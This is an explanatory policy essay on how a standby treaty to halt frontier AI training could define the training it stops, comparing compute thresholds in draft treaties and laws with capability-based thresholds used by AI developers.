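# How to Define the AI Training That a Halt Treaty Would Stop, Years Before the Halt

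## What a halt treaty has to define, and why an early definition is hard

A standby agreement is a treaty that states negotiate in advance and whose main obligations begin only when the parties activate it. In AI policy, the obligation under discussion is a halt, in which companies and governments would stop training new frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their time) while existing models stayed in use. Such a treaty needs articles on inspection, disputes and withdrawal, all of which depend on the clause that defines covered training, the training that has to stop.

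No state has signed such a treaty, and the governments of the United States and China have so far refused to slow AI by regulation, according to *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, in Nautilus. Among related proposals, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommended a conditional treaty under which public safety institutes would audit large models during development, and states would pause any model that the institutes judged an unacceptable risk. Under that treaty, officials would examine each model before deciding whether to pause it. A standby halt would stop a whole class of training at once, most of which no official would have examined, so the drafters have to define the class beforehand.

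Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, come closer to the standby idea with "off-the-shelf" or "dormant" treaties. Their precedent is the phase-down of hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerant gases. A US-led amendment was fully drafted years before states agreed on the Kigali Amendment in 2016. They think that states must fix the scope of such a treaty in the first draft and leave the tailoring for later. This was fairly easy for refrigerants, because a drafter could list the gases, and a gas listed in 2010 was the same gas in 2016. Frontier training is harder to define in advance because it keeps changing. A run that leads the field one year may be ordinary two years later, and the treaty text may not mention the technique behind the next advance.

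Some of the pressure to prepare comes from inside the industry. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement with more than a thousand signatories, including Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (AI systems doing AI research). They want to prepare early because society may need "the option to buy time", and competition keeps each company and each country from slowing down alone. Wilkinson and colleagues add that decision-makers have little time to react in a crisis and should not negotiate from scratch.

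Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down now. They also did not describe what a slowdown would cover. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, assessed the letter and called "pacing" a vague term that could include many policies. One question left open was which research activities pacing should cover, and anyone drafting a halt has to answer it.

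### How developers make a model, and how to count the work

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in an architecture. Training exposes the model to data and adjusts the parameters. Developers begin with pre-training, in which a language model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict the next one. Any later change they make to the parameters is post-training. This includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software strengthens whatever led to success. Using the trained model is called inference, and it leaves the parameters unchanged.

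A halt on training would not stop inference. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that developers could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and everyone could go on using today's systems exactly as before. Training and inference are harder to separate inside a data centre. During reinforcement learning, the model has to produce many attempts before its parameters are adjusted, and producing attempts is inference. Chips in a training run can therefore spend much of their time on work that resembles ordinary use.

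The usual measure of a training run is its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication or one addition. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and a treaty clause that confused the two would not work. Heim and Koessler (2024) connect them with an example in *Training Compute Thresholds*. An NVIDIA A100 chip performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, so a week of running at that speed comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

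Developers can estimate the total before they start, from two numbers that they choose themselves:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six has a simple origin. When the model reads a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. To learn from the token, the computer then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter contributed to the error, and this costs about twice as much, another four. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

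6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

At the peak speed in Heim and Koessler's example, that is about 33,000 chip-weeks, or about 2,600 A100s running for three months. Real runs fall well short of peak speed. At 40 percent of peak, the same job would need about 6,400 chips over the same three months.

The formula is a rule of thumb, and lawyers could dispute how to apply it. Many recent models activate only part of their parameters for each token, and then only the active part belongs in the calculation. The formula omits the extra computation that very long texts require. It also doesn't specify whether to count abandoned runs, small experiments, or the computation used to generate artificial training data. Heim and Koessler acknowledged in 2024 that no standard method of measurement existed, but thought the details were not critical because the compute in the largest runs was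 growing about fourfold a year. That is a fair answer for the laws they had in mind, which mostly impose duties to notify and test. Under a prohibition, companies will contest the measurement, because a factor of two can decide whether they may train their next model at all.

They also advised regulators to count only the computation used in pre-training, partly because fine-tuning then usually took about 1 percent as much. Two years later, Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, called limits on post-training a natural part of any slowdown. A treaty drafted in 2024 on the best advice of the time would not have counted post-training.

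### Two kinds of error and four tests

A definition can fail by missing dangerous training or by catching harmless training. Heim and Koessler describe both errors for a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which the rules apply. Lowering the threshold covers more models that pose little risk, while raising it lets more risky ones through. To reduce both errors at once, drafters would need a measure that tracks danger more closely than computation does, but the candidates Heim and Koessler considered, such as risk estimates or tests of what a model can do, are much harder to apply.

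The two errors also do damage at different times. If the definition misses a dangerous run, the development that the halt was meant to stop continues during the halt, and every party that complied has a reason to leave. A definition that catches too much may defeat the treaty years earlier, because a government that expects to lose its medical research models can refuse to ratify it, or ratify it and then never vote to activate it.

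Any proposed wording can be judged by whether officials can apply it before a training run starts, whether a rival state can check compliance, how much harmless work it would stop, and whether it will still fit years later.

Timing matters more for a halt than for most regulation, because a finished model is a file that anyone with access can copy. A test that works only on a finished model comes after the training it should have prevented. Testing at intervals during the run, as Scholefield and colleagues propose, shortens the delay but doesn't eliminate it. A compute threshold can be applied before training starts, since the developer has to decide the size of the run in order to book the chips. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), lawmakers use compute thresholds mainly because they are an easy, if imperfect, way to spot potentially dangerous systems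 in advance. Heim and Koessler did not use capability tests as the first filter, also because of timing.

Checking by a rival is more demanding than checking by a regulator, because each government will assume that the other may cheat. Physical quantities help because, as Heim and Koessler point out, companies that rent out computing power can confirm how much a customer used without revealing the customer's secrets. Large training runs are also easier to detect. Members of a research group that favours a pause write in *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, published in Mint, that a single computer training a small model may be impossible to detect, whereas a run well beyond the current frontier would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years.

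If a treaty's wording depends on what the training data teach, or on the purpose of an experiment, checking compliance requires people inside the laboratory. Choussat and Khoja believe this can be done without new technology. They propose that American and Chinese inspectors work on site in each other's leading companies, with read-only access to code, logs and internal messages, and they expect these inspectors could enforce even detailed limits on post-training. Wilkinson and colleagues judge that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights (the parameters) and training processes. Choussat and Khoja answer such objections by arguing that rival states can already steal most of those secrets. They may be right, but a government that tolerates foreign spying can still refuse to admit foreign inspectors. Someone drafting years ahead cannot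 know how much access the parties will grant when the halt begins, which is a reason to choose a wording that outsiders can check.

The question about harmless work matters because "training" covers so much. A hospital that fine-tunes an existing model on its own records is adjusting parameters, and so is a company that trains its model to resist manipulation by users. IFP would limit any intervention to development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and would let existing capabilities spread as fast as possible. Choussat and Khoja suggest a list of permitted domains, including safety training and narrow work in medicine. Such a list would spare a lot of useful research, but inspectors would have to judge a training run's purpose, which is much harder for a rival to check than its size.

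How long a definition keeps fitting depends on how fast AI advances. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. "Time Horizon 1.1" (METR, January 2026) put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (METR, May 2026) put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The comparison is rough, because METR corrected its recent values downwards between the two publications and calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. IFP cites a slower pace, with task length doubling about every seven months. If that pace held, models would manage tasks about 35 times as long after three years.

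AI advances partly through better algorithms and data, which let developers get more from the same amount of computation. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede that models trained at their draft's cap will be more capable by the time the agreement takes effect, potentially much more. This is a reason to lower a threshold over time. Heim and Koessler also list reasons to raise one. Experience may show that models above the threshold pose limited risks, and cheaper computing may bring ever smaller developers under rules meant for the largest. A drafter therefore cannot be sure whether the threshold will need to rise or fall.

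### Signature, entry into force and activation

A standby treaty has three dates, which are signature, entry into force and activation. Its definition has to work on the last of them. By signature, governments have settled the wording. The treaty enters into force later, once enough states have ratified it; from then on it binds them, and any technical body it creates can begin work. Activation is the day the halt starts, either because the parties decide on it or because an agreed trigger has occurred. Wilkinson and colleagues separate the early steps, putting drafting first and leaving the harder questions of enforcement and sovereignty to a phase of approval and entry into force. They also propose "red lines", levels of risk agreed in advance that would activate certain protocols if breached. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) takes up the separate problem of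 ending a halt and the conditions for relaxing the limits.

What the clause covers can depend on which date it refers to. Suppose it prohibits training any model "more capable than existing models". If "existing" refers to the day of signature, companies may lawfully train more capable models before the halt begins, and the clause would then forbid them to do so again. If it refers to the day of activation, the limit is set by the most capable models that exist that day, a level nobody could have known at signature. A limit stated in FLOP has the same meaning on all three dates, but its weakness is that it is based on the drafters' view of danger at signature.

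The treaty needs a rule for training runs already under way when the halt is activated. A large run can last for months, so several will probably be unfinished that day. If the clause covers only runs that start after activation, developers who see a halt approaching will hurry to start new ones. If it covers all parameter updates after activation, companies must stop their runs partway through, and the treaty has to specify what they may do with a partly trained model.

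The power to correct the definition also depends on whether the treaty has entered into force. Between signature and that point, no treaty body has authority to change anything, and a government that thinks the threshold is out of date can only ask the others to reopen the text. After entry into force, a technical body could revise the definition while the halt is dormant, if the parties gave it that power. States would also have to use the dormant years to compile records of their chips and get inspectors used to the sites, because a rival cannot check a FLOP total on the day of activation if nobody has been counting the chips.

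## Defining covered training by the amount of computation

The simplest way to define covered training is to set a limit in FLOP and stop every run above it, whatever the model is for. The most detailed treaty text of this kind is the draft that Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's researchers want governments to prevent superintelligent AI until someone knows how to build it safely. In their notes to the draft, Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting system, but chose computation because nobody can confidently predict those capabilities in advance. In a post explaining the numbers, MIRI repeated that "we can only know the capabilities of an AI after it is trained". By then, it may be impossible to contain a dangerous model.

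Companies forecast how good a model will be using scaling laws, which are curves that relate the FLOP in pre-training to the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. MIRI argues that a loss figure is uninformative by itself. Someone has to connect it to test scores, and then connect those scores to what the model could do in the world, which is notoriously hard. The curves also assume that algorithms and data quality stay the same, and both are improving fast. MIRI thinks forecasts might become reliable during a halt if research on algorithms had really stopped, but drafters have to choose the treaty's wording years before then.

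*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that capability tests have a further weakness. Testers look for the dangers they have thought of and can miss the rest, whereas a FLOP limit needs no list of dangers. A FLOP limit also gives diplomats less to argue about. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and argue that such caps pre-empt disputes over the meaning of qualitative language. The two governments could still disagree about the size of a particular explosion, but not about the limit.

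### The numbers in the draft treaties

Article II of the MIRI draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". The definition explicitly includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play, in which a model learns by competing against itself. It can be this broad because Article IV sorts runs by size.

The draft treaty lets developers train with up to 10^22 FLOP without permission. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the government concerned must report the run before it starts and provide the code, access to the data and an estimate of the FLOP. On-site American and Chinese inspectors must then check that the run uses only techniques on an approved list and approve it in writing. The treaty's technical body can pause the run later if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities. The draft prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP, and further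 training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP because they expect models trained with less to be safe with current algorithms, and the limit leaves some room for better algorithms. Several strong models of 2025 used more computation than this. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and about 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B. MIRI estimates that a training run at the limit costs around a million dollars.

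The lower limit, 10^22 FLOP, is based on what a small group of chips can do. Sixteen of NVIDIA's H100 chips, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed. They would reach the lower limit, which triggers reporting, in 7.3 days and the ban's limit of 10^24 FLOP in two years. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a hobbyist would not cross the lower limit by accident, and models of that size have so far appeared innocuous.

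These numbers are all provisional. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the same text on a 2025 book's website, If Anyone Builds It, has the same limits and describes its numbers as guesses.

Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had proposed the same upper limit two years earlier. His draft prohibits developing, possessing or using models above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, so the parties would have to switch off existing ones. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models of that size by mid-2025, and their own draft leaves them in service. Miotti's lower limit, the "Danger Threshold", is 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of MIRI's. Crossing it has milder consequences, since each state regulates its own developers, for instance by requiring audits and risk assessments, and no approval from foreign inspectors is needed.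 It is odd that the upper limit is the same in both drafts, because MIRI cites an estimate that developers need only about a third as much computation each year to reach the same capability. By that estimate, a ban at 10^24 FLOP would have allowed considerably more capable models in 2025 than in 2023.

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) would apply its pause to any model that is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, has more than 10^12 parameters, or is expected to exceed the capabilities of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The last criterion requires the kind of forecast that MIRI considers impossible.

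Existing laws also use compute thresholds, but the duties they impose are lighter than a halt. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the EU AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A commenter on MIRI's post said that California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, including fine-tuning. The commenter warned that policymakers might dismiss a threshold of 10^24 because current regulations don't treat models trained with that much computation as frontier models.

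| Text | Threshold in FLOP | What follows above it |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti, lower limit | 10^21 | National regulation, such as audits |
| Scher and colleagues, lower limit | 10^22 | Report, and approval by American and Chinese inspectors |
| Miotti, upper limit | 10^24 | Ban on development, possession and use |
| Scher and colleagues, upper limit | 10^24 | Ban on training |
| PauseAI | 10^25 (or 10^12 parameters, or capabilities expected to exceed GPT-4's) | Training only if safety can be guaranteed |
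| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to evaluate and report |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The model counts as a "frontier model" |

The bans begin at a tenth or a hundredth of the amount of computation at which the laws begin to require reports. One would expect a legislature to set the reporting threshold below the ban threshold, because a mistaken ban does more harm than a mistaken reporting requirement.

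### What to count

A developer whose training run uses twice the permitted computation has a strong incentive to ask which operations count. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) found only two sets of published guidance on this question, one from an industry group and one a draft by the European Commission. They recommend counting all the computation a developer uses in developing the final system, because developers can exploit any exclusion. The European Commission's final guidelines also start from a broad rule but then list exemptions. Neither the paper nor the Commission's guidelines were written for a prohibition.

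A limit on computation must also specify how to count operations in different number formats. Chips can do arithmetic on numbers of 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits, and usually work faster on the shorter ones. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, so his limit, read literally, doesn't cover a run in 16-bit arithmetic. Even if a tribunal converted by bit length, 10^24 operations in 16 bits would count as only 5 × 10^23. Scher and colleagues count either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher. Their definition doesn't specify the conversion, but if it follows bit length, as their measure of chip speed does, 10^24 operations in 8 bits count as 10^24, and the same number in 32 bits counts as 2 × 10^24. A developer therefore gains no extra allowance by going below 16 bits. The European Commission counts every operation equally, which is easier to apply and closes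 the same loophole.

Reinforcement learning needs its own rule because the model produces many attempts, called rollouts, and may learn from only a few. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, while training on one usually takes six. Suppose the model makes ten attempts for each one it learns from. For each token it learns from, producing the attempts then takes 20 operations per parameter and learning takes 6, so a treaty that counted only the learning would record less than a quarter of the work. The MIRI draft names reinforcement learning as training, but neither it nor the Commission's guidelines has an express rule on rollouts. The guidelines do have a similar rule for synthetic data, meaning training data that a model has generated. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. A treaty could apply the same rule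 to rollouts in one sentence, and inspectors would then not need to separate generation from learning within a run.

Synthetic data raises the question of how far back to count computation. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data, since nobody can reliably tell it from other public text. A company could exploit this by publishing its own synthetic data shortly before training on it. Casper and colleagues would also exempt open resources, but suggest counting any that the developer released within, say, six months before the project began.

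Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Casper and colleagues want to include the teacher's training computation in the new model's total. The Commission's draft guidelines did so, but the final text exempts it. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the training of DeepSeek-R1, although R1's outputs were used to train V3. In a halt treaty, the stricter rule would ban distillation from any large model. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 would start with a count of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the MIRI limit, before its own training began. Some drafters may want that, but they should write it as a ban on distillation, so that governments know what they are signing.

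Definitions differ on whether failed runs count toward a FLOP limit. The Commission leaves out exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data. Casper and colleagues count discarded branches of a project, because a developer who trains twenty models with 10^23 FLOP each and keeps the best has used 2 × 10^24 FLOP to get it. The MIRI draft sets its limits per run, so each of the twenty would need approval and none would be prohibited. Counting by project is harder to evade, but nobody knows at the start how many attempts will fail, so it loses the main advantage of a FLOP limit, which is that the total is known in advance. A treaty could keep the limit per run and require a running, itemised account of each project, of the kind Casper and colleagues propose, so that inspectors notice when a developer is using a series of small runs in place of a large one.

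Outsiders can check part of this account. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that a customer's total computation is an upper bound on any single run. If a company uses less than 10^24 FLOP at a data centre during the year, no run there can have broken the ban, and the inspectors don't need to examine its code. The check works better if the treaty counts every operation that the chips perform. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and compute them again, which can add about a third to a run's computation if they repeat the whole forward pass (8 operations per parameter and token instead of 6). The Commission doesn't count this repetition. Casper and colleagues object to the exclusion, and for a treaty they are right, because a rival who measures only the chips' activity cannot distinguish the repeated operations from the rest.

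The treaty text also needs a margin of error. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 percent. That margin is acceptable for a notification duty, but under a ban at 10^24 FLOP, a run that the developer honestly estimated at 8 × 10^23 could turn out to be illegal. If the treaty puts that risk on the developer, the highest safe estimate is about 7.7 × 10^23.

### Runs under way on activation day

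Scher and colleagues wrote their draft for immediate use, and Article IV has no transition rule for unfinished runs. Under the nearest provision, a government that finds a run above the limits must report and halt it, and the run may resume only if the technical body approves. If this provision were applied on activation day, it would stop every large run partway through.

The provision doesn't specify which FLOP count toward the limit. A run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP might have used 1.5 × 10^24 when the halt begins. If the count goes back to the first step, the developer is already over the limit and must stop. If the count starts at zero on activation day, the remaining 5 × 10^23 are lawful, and the developer finishes a model trained with twice the permitted computation. A third result is possible because the draft treats any training of an AI "created before this Agreement entered into force"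 as post-training. If a partly trained model counts as created, the developer may add only 10^23. A standby treaty would have to refer to activation here instead of entry into force. Counting from the first step is the safest choice because developers then gain nothing by starting early. It may force them to abandon an expensive run, but that is easier to defend if they have known the rule for years.

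Smaller training runs, between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, need written approval, but no inspector will have given any before the halt begins. The parties could collect reports and issue approvals while the treaty is dormant. They could also practice stopping runs. Miotti would require states to test regularly whether they can halt a training run before or immediately after it crosses the limit.

### Hooker's objection and MIRI's reply

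Counting computation carefully is of little use if the total is a poor guide to danger. Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between computation and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", so fixed thresholds are likely to fail. Cohere, the AI company whose research group she led, published a policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*, that refers readers to her essay.

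She argues in part that small models keep improving. On one public leaderboard, the best daily scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39 percent to about 77 percent in two years, and many larger models scored lower. She attributes the gains to cleaner data, distillation and better training methods. Developers can also improve a model after training, without adding to its training FLOP, by letting it reason for longer or giving it tools. She adds that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number.

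The leaderboard evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares parameters, and a small model trained on a lot of text can use more computation than a larger one. In the European Commission's calculations, a model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, while one with 3.8 billion took 7.5 × 10^22, because the smaller model had processed about eleven times as many tokens. Still, MIRI's examples support Hooker's main point that computation is a rough measure of capability. MIRI describes 10^24 FLOP as far below the frontier models of the time, yet it also calls DeepSeek-R1 near-frontier, and R1 needed only four times that amount.

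Later work has strengthened the part of her argument about what happens after training. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), more computation during use could make a model below the threshold as capable as models above it. But the paper adds that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual computation might waste most of it unless researchers first found good ways to use it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still treats falling compute requirements as the most widely discussed structural threat to such rules.

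Nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence, or even a system that automates AI research. MIRI argues that governments should therefore set a low limit, to reduce the risk that developers reach a dangerous level without knowing it. MIRI admits that this is still a gamble. It is betting that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement begins, and that 10^22 FLOP is too little even with whatever people discover illegally afterwards.

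This only partly answers Hooker. She was writing about laws that select models for scrutiny, where a badly placed threshold wastes the time of scarce officials. A halt is meant to prevent a catastrophe, so covering harmless runs is a smaller failure than missing the one that causes it, and a rough measure may be good enough if the limit is low. But the argument from uncertainty supports any lower limit equally well, including 10^23 or 10^22 FLOP. Another commenter on MIRI's post thinks that a superintelligence might need only 10^20 FLOP, roughly a day of computation on one H100. The commenter considers a limit that low impractical to enforce and wants a plan that doesn't depend on enforcing it.

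MIRI therefore keeps its threshold at 10^24 FLOP because it wants the world to have the most advanced AI that is safe and wants to avoid accidental violations, not because of its estimate of danger. It also acknowledges that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10^24 on 1,000 chips, so each reduction in the threshold makes it harder for a rival to check compliance. No compute threshold, however low, restricts improvements in how existing models are used. For the danger from new methods, MIRI relies on separate limits on research. It also assumed that the agreement would take effect within one or two years. A standby treaty may wait longer to take effect, and the margin that made 10^24 look cautious shrinks in the meantime.

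### What a low number costs

Even people who favour compute thresholds have warned against using them this way. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute thresholds are too imperfect a measure to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends them for registration, where a mistake means some paperwork for a company, but asks for careful cost-benefit analysis before they are used to restrict developers. It adds that they may be the only workable measure until governments can evaluate AI systems well. A drafter who accepts this should still give the parties an estimate of the downsides of restricting training by compute.

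*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends using thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. By mid-2025, several times that many models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, if development continues. A ban activated then with a limit of 10^24 FLOP would stop work at many companies that are far from the frontier.

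Some of this work has no plausible connection with superintelligence. To show what does not count as general-purpose AI, the Commission lists hypothetical models trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribe speech, sharpen images, play chess or model the weather. The MIRI draft would make any of them illegal if its training used slightly more computation. The draft's approval rule would cover much smaller models. The Commission calculated that eight existing models, most with between 600 million and 4 billion parameters, took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Under the MIRI draft, a university would have to wait for inspectors from two governments before training a comparable model, and either government could refuse. *If Anyone Builds It* has a less strict rule that treats 30 days without a response as approval, although the agency may extend the period. For most developers,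 that difference would matter more than doubling or halving the threshold.

A single threshold would also burden developers unevenly. Hooker points out that models covering many languages need more computation for each language they add, while biological models need relatively little. The threshold would therefore restrict a ministry that wants a model for a dozen national languages more than it would restrict some of the biological work that worries security officials. The US executive order of 2023 had a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. By Hooker's account, a developer could avoid it by keeping the biological share of the data below half.

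Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, a technical body may exempt runs above 10^24 FLOP for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, unless the United States or China vetoes the exemption. The Commission uses a filter that requires less judgement of purpose. It normally treats a model as general-purpose only if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A treaty with the same filter would automatically exclude weather and chess models, and inspectors could confirm the type of output from the code. A speech transcriber would still be covered, since it produces text, and would need an individual exemption. If the technical body can grant these exemptions while the treaty is dormant, governments will know which of their projects could continue during a halt before they vote to activate it.

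## Defining covered training by what the model can do

The MIRI draft needs exemptions because a weather model and a system that plans cyberattacks can take the same number of FLOP to train. A clause based on capability would not need them, because it would stop only training that takes a model past a stated threshold, such as being able to break into well-defended networks or do the work of a team of AI researchers. All other training would stay legal, including a 10^26 FLOP run for a weather model.

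The argument for such a clause is that danger comes from ability, and computation is only a sign of ability. As algorithms improve, the same FLOP limit allows more capable models. Breaking into a power company's network does the same harm whether the model took 10^26 FLOP to train or 10^23, so a limit on that ability keeps its meaning in the years before the halt. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also prefers a capability measure, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computation more efficiently, which a FLOP count misses.

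Governments may also find a capability clause easier to sign than a FLOP limit. IFP observes that people disagree about slowing AI research partly because they make different predictions about how far automation can go, and that concrete thresholds might let them compromise. A government that thinks automated AI research is decades away would expect to give up little by promising to stop there, and much more by accepting a FLOP limit that its companies are certain to reach.

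OpenAI, one of the companies that a halt would bind, has now made a version of this case. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, argue that even a perfectly aligned AI (one that pursues the goals people intended) may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. They want limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety techniques improve. They also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, they do not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, in a post that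 NDTV Profit reproduced in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

### Capability clauses that already exist

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of 2025, a set of rules the company wrote for itself, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. "Path to Astra" (OpenAI, September 2026) placed a model, GPT-6 Astra, at this level for the first time. The definition is close to what a treaty would need, because it describes a danger and applies however the model was built. But words such as "many" and "well-protected" are vague. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and took until 1 September to decide. Two rival governments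 would probably need longer, since OpenAI had complete access to its own model and no opponent contesting the result.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research itself is a sustained doubling in the speed of progress that is attributable to AI. This is close to the danger that worries many supporters of a halt, but nobody can observe how fast the same research would have gone without AI. OpenAI's recent figures on loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, show how much the result depends on estimating that speed. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen 7.1 times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 until then. OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computation, and only partly to automation, as The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI Calls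 For Common AI Safety Limits*. If people and chips alone would have made the loss fall four times faster, AI accounts for a factor of 7.1 / 4, or about 1.8, which is below a twofold threshold. If they would have made it fall only three times faster, the factor is about 2.4, which is above it. Anthropic does not base its test on OpenAI's loss figures, but any other measure of progress would also require an estimate of how fast research would have gone without AI.

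Researchers even disagree about whether progress has sped up. IFP reports that Anthropic's Mythos models are on a new, steeper trend on Anthropic's own benchmarks, while benchmarks from Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a redrafted bill in the US Congress, would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. This would help a little, because auditors could see how much of the research AI had done, but they still couldn't see how fast people would have done it.

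Some legislators have tried to directly define the AI they want to prevent. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, covers AI that outperforms people at most kinds of thinking or could destroy or disempower humanity. The bill also restricts systems that might contribute to building such AI, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The definition is politically attractive because few people would defend building what it describes. But officials have no safe way to test whether a system could disempower humanity, and a good programming assistant arguably contributes to whatever its users build, so the bill might restrict it too.

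The US government has given the word "superintelligence" a much wider meaning. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order, which Hindustan Times printed in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition that reflects the capabilities of today's frontier systems. In the meantime, the new term covers everything that "artificial intelligence" covers in existing law, including spam filters. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* gives the existing definition as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments.

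The 60 days ran out on 28 November, and the government appears to have published no definition. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) describes a plan to make listed companies use the term but mentions no new meaning for it. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order does not say whether the proposal will be public, and that only Congress can change the statutory definition. A halt on training "Super Intelligence" that used the present US definition would stop work on spam filters, so treaty drafters should avoid the term or define it themselves.

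### Whether a test can come before the danger

MIRI rejected capability limits because developers learn what a model can do only after training it. But training takes months, and developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. Officials could test each checkpoint and stop the run when the model comes near the limit. Business Standard reports that the companies that signed the White House accord of 29 September made a voluntary promise to monitor capabilities during both training and deployment. According to Diario TI, Dario Amodei wants public agencies or licensed third parties to test models and have the power to block training, and he wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor.

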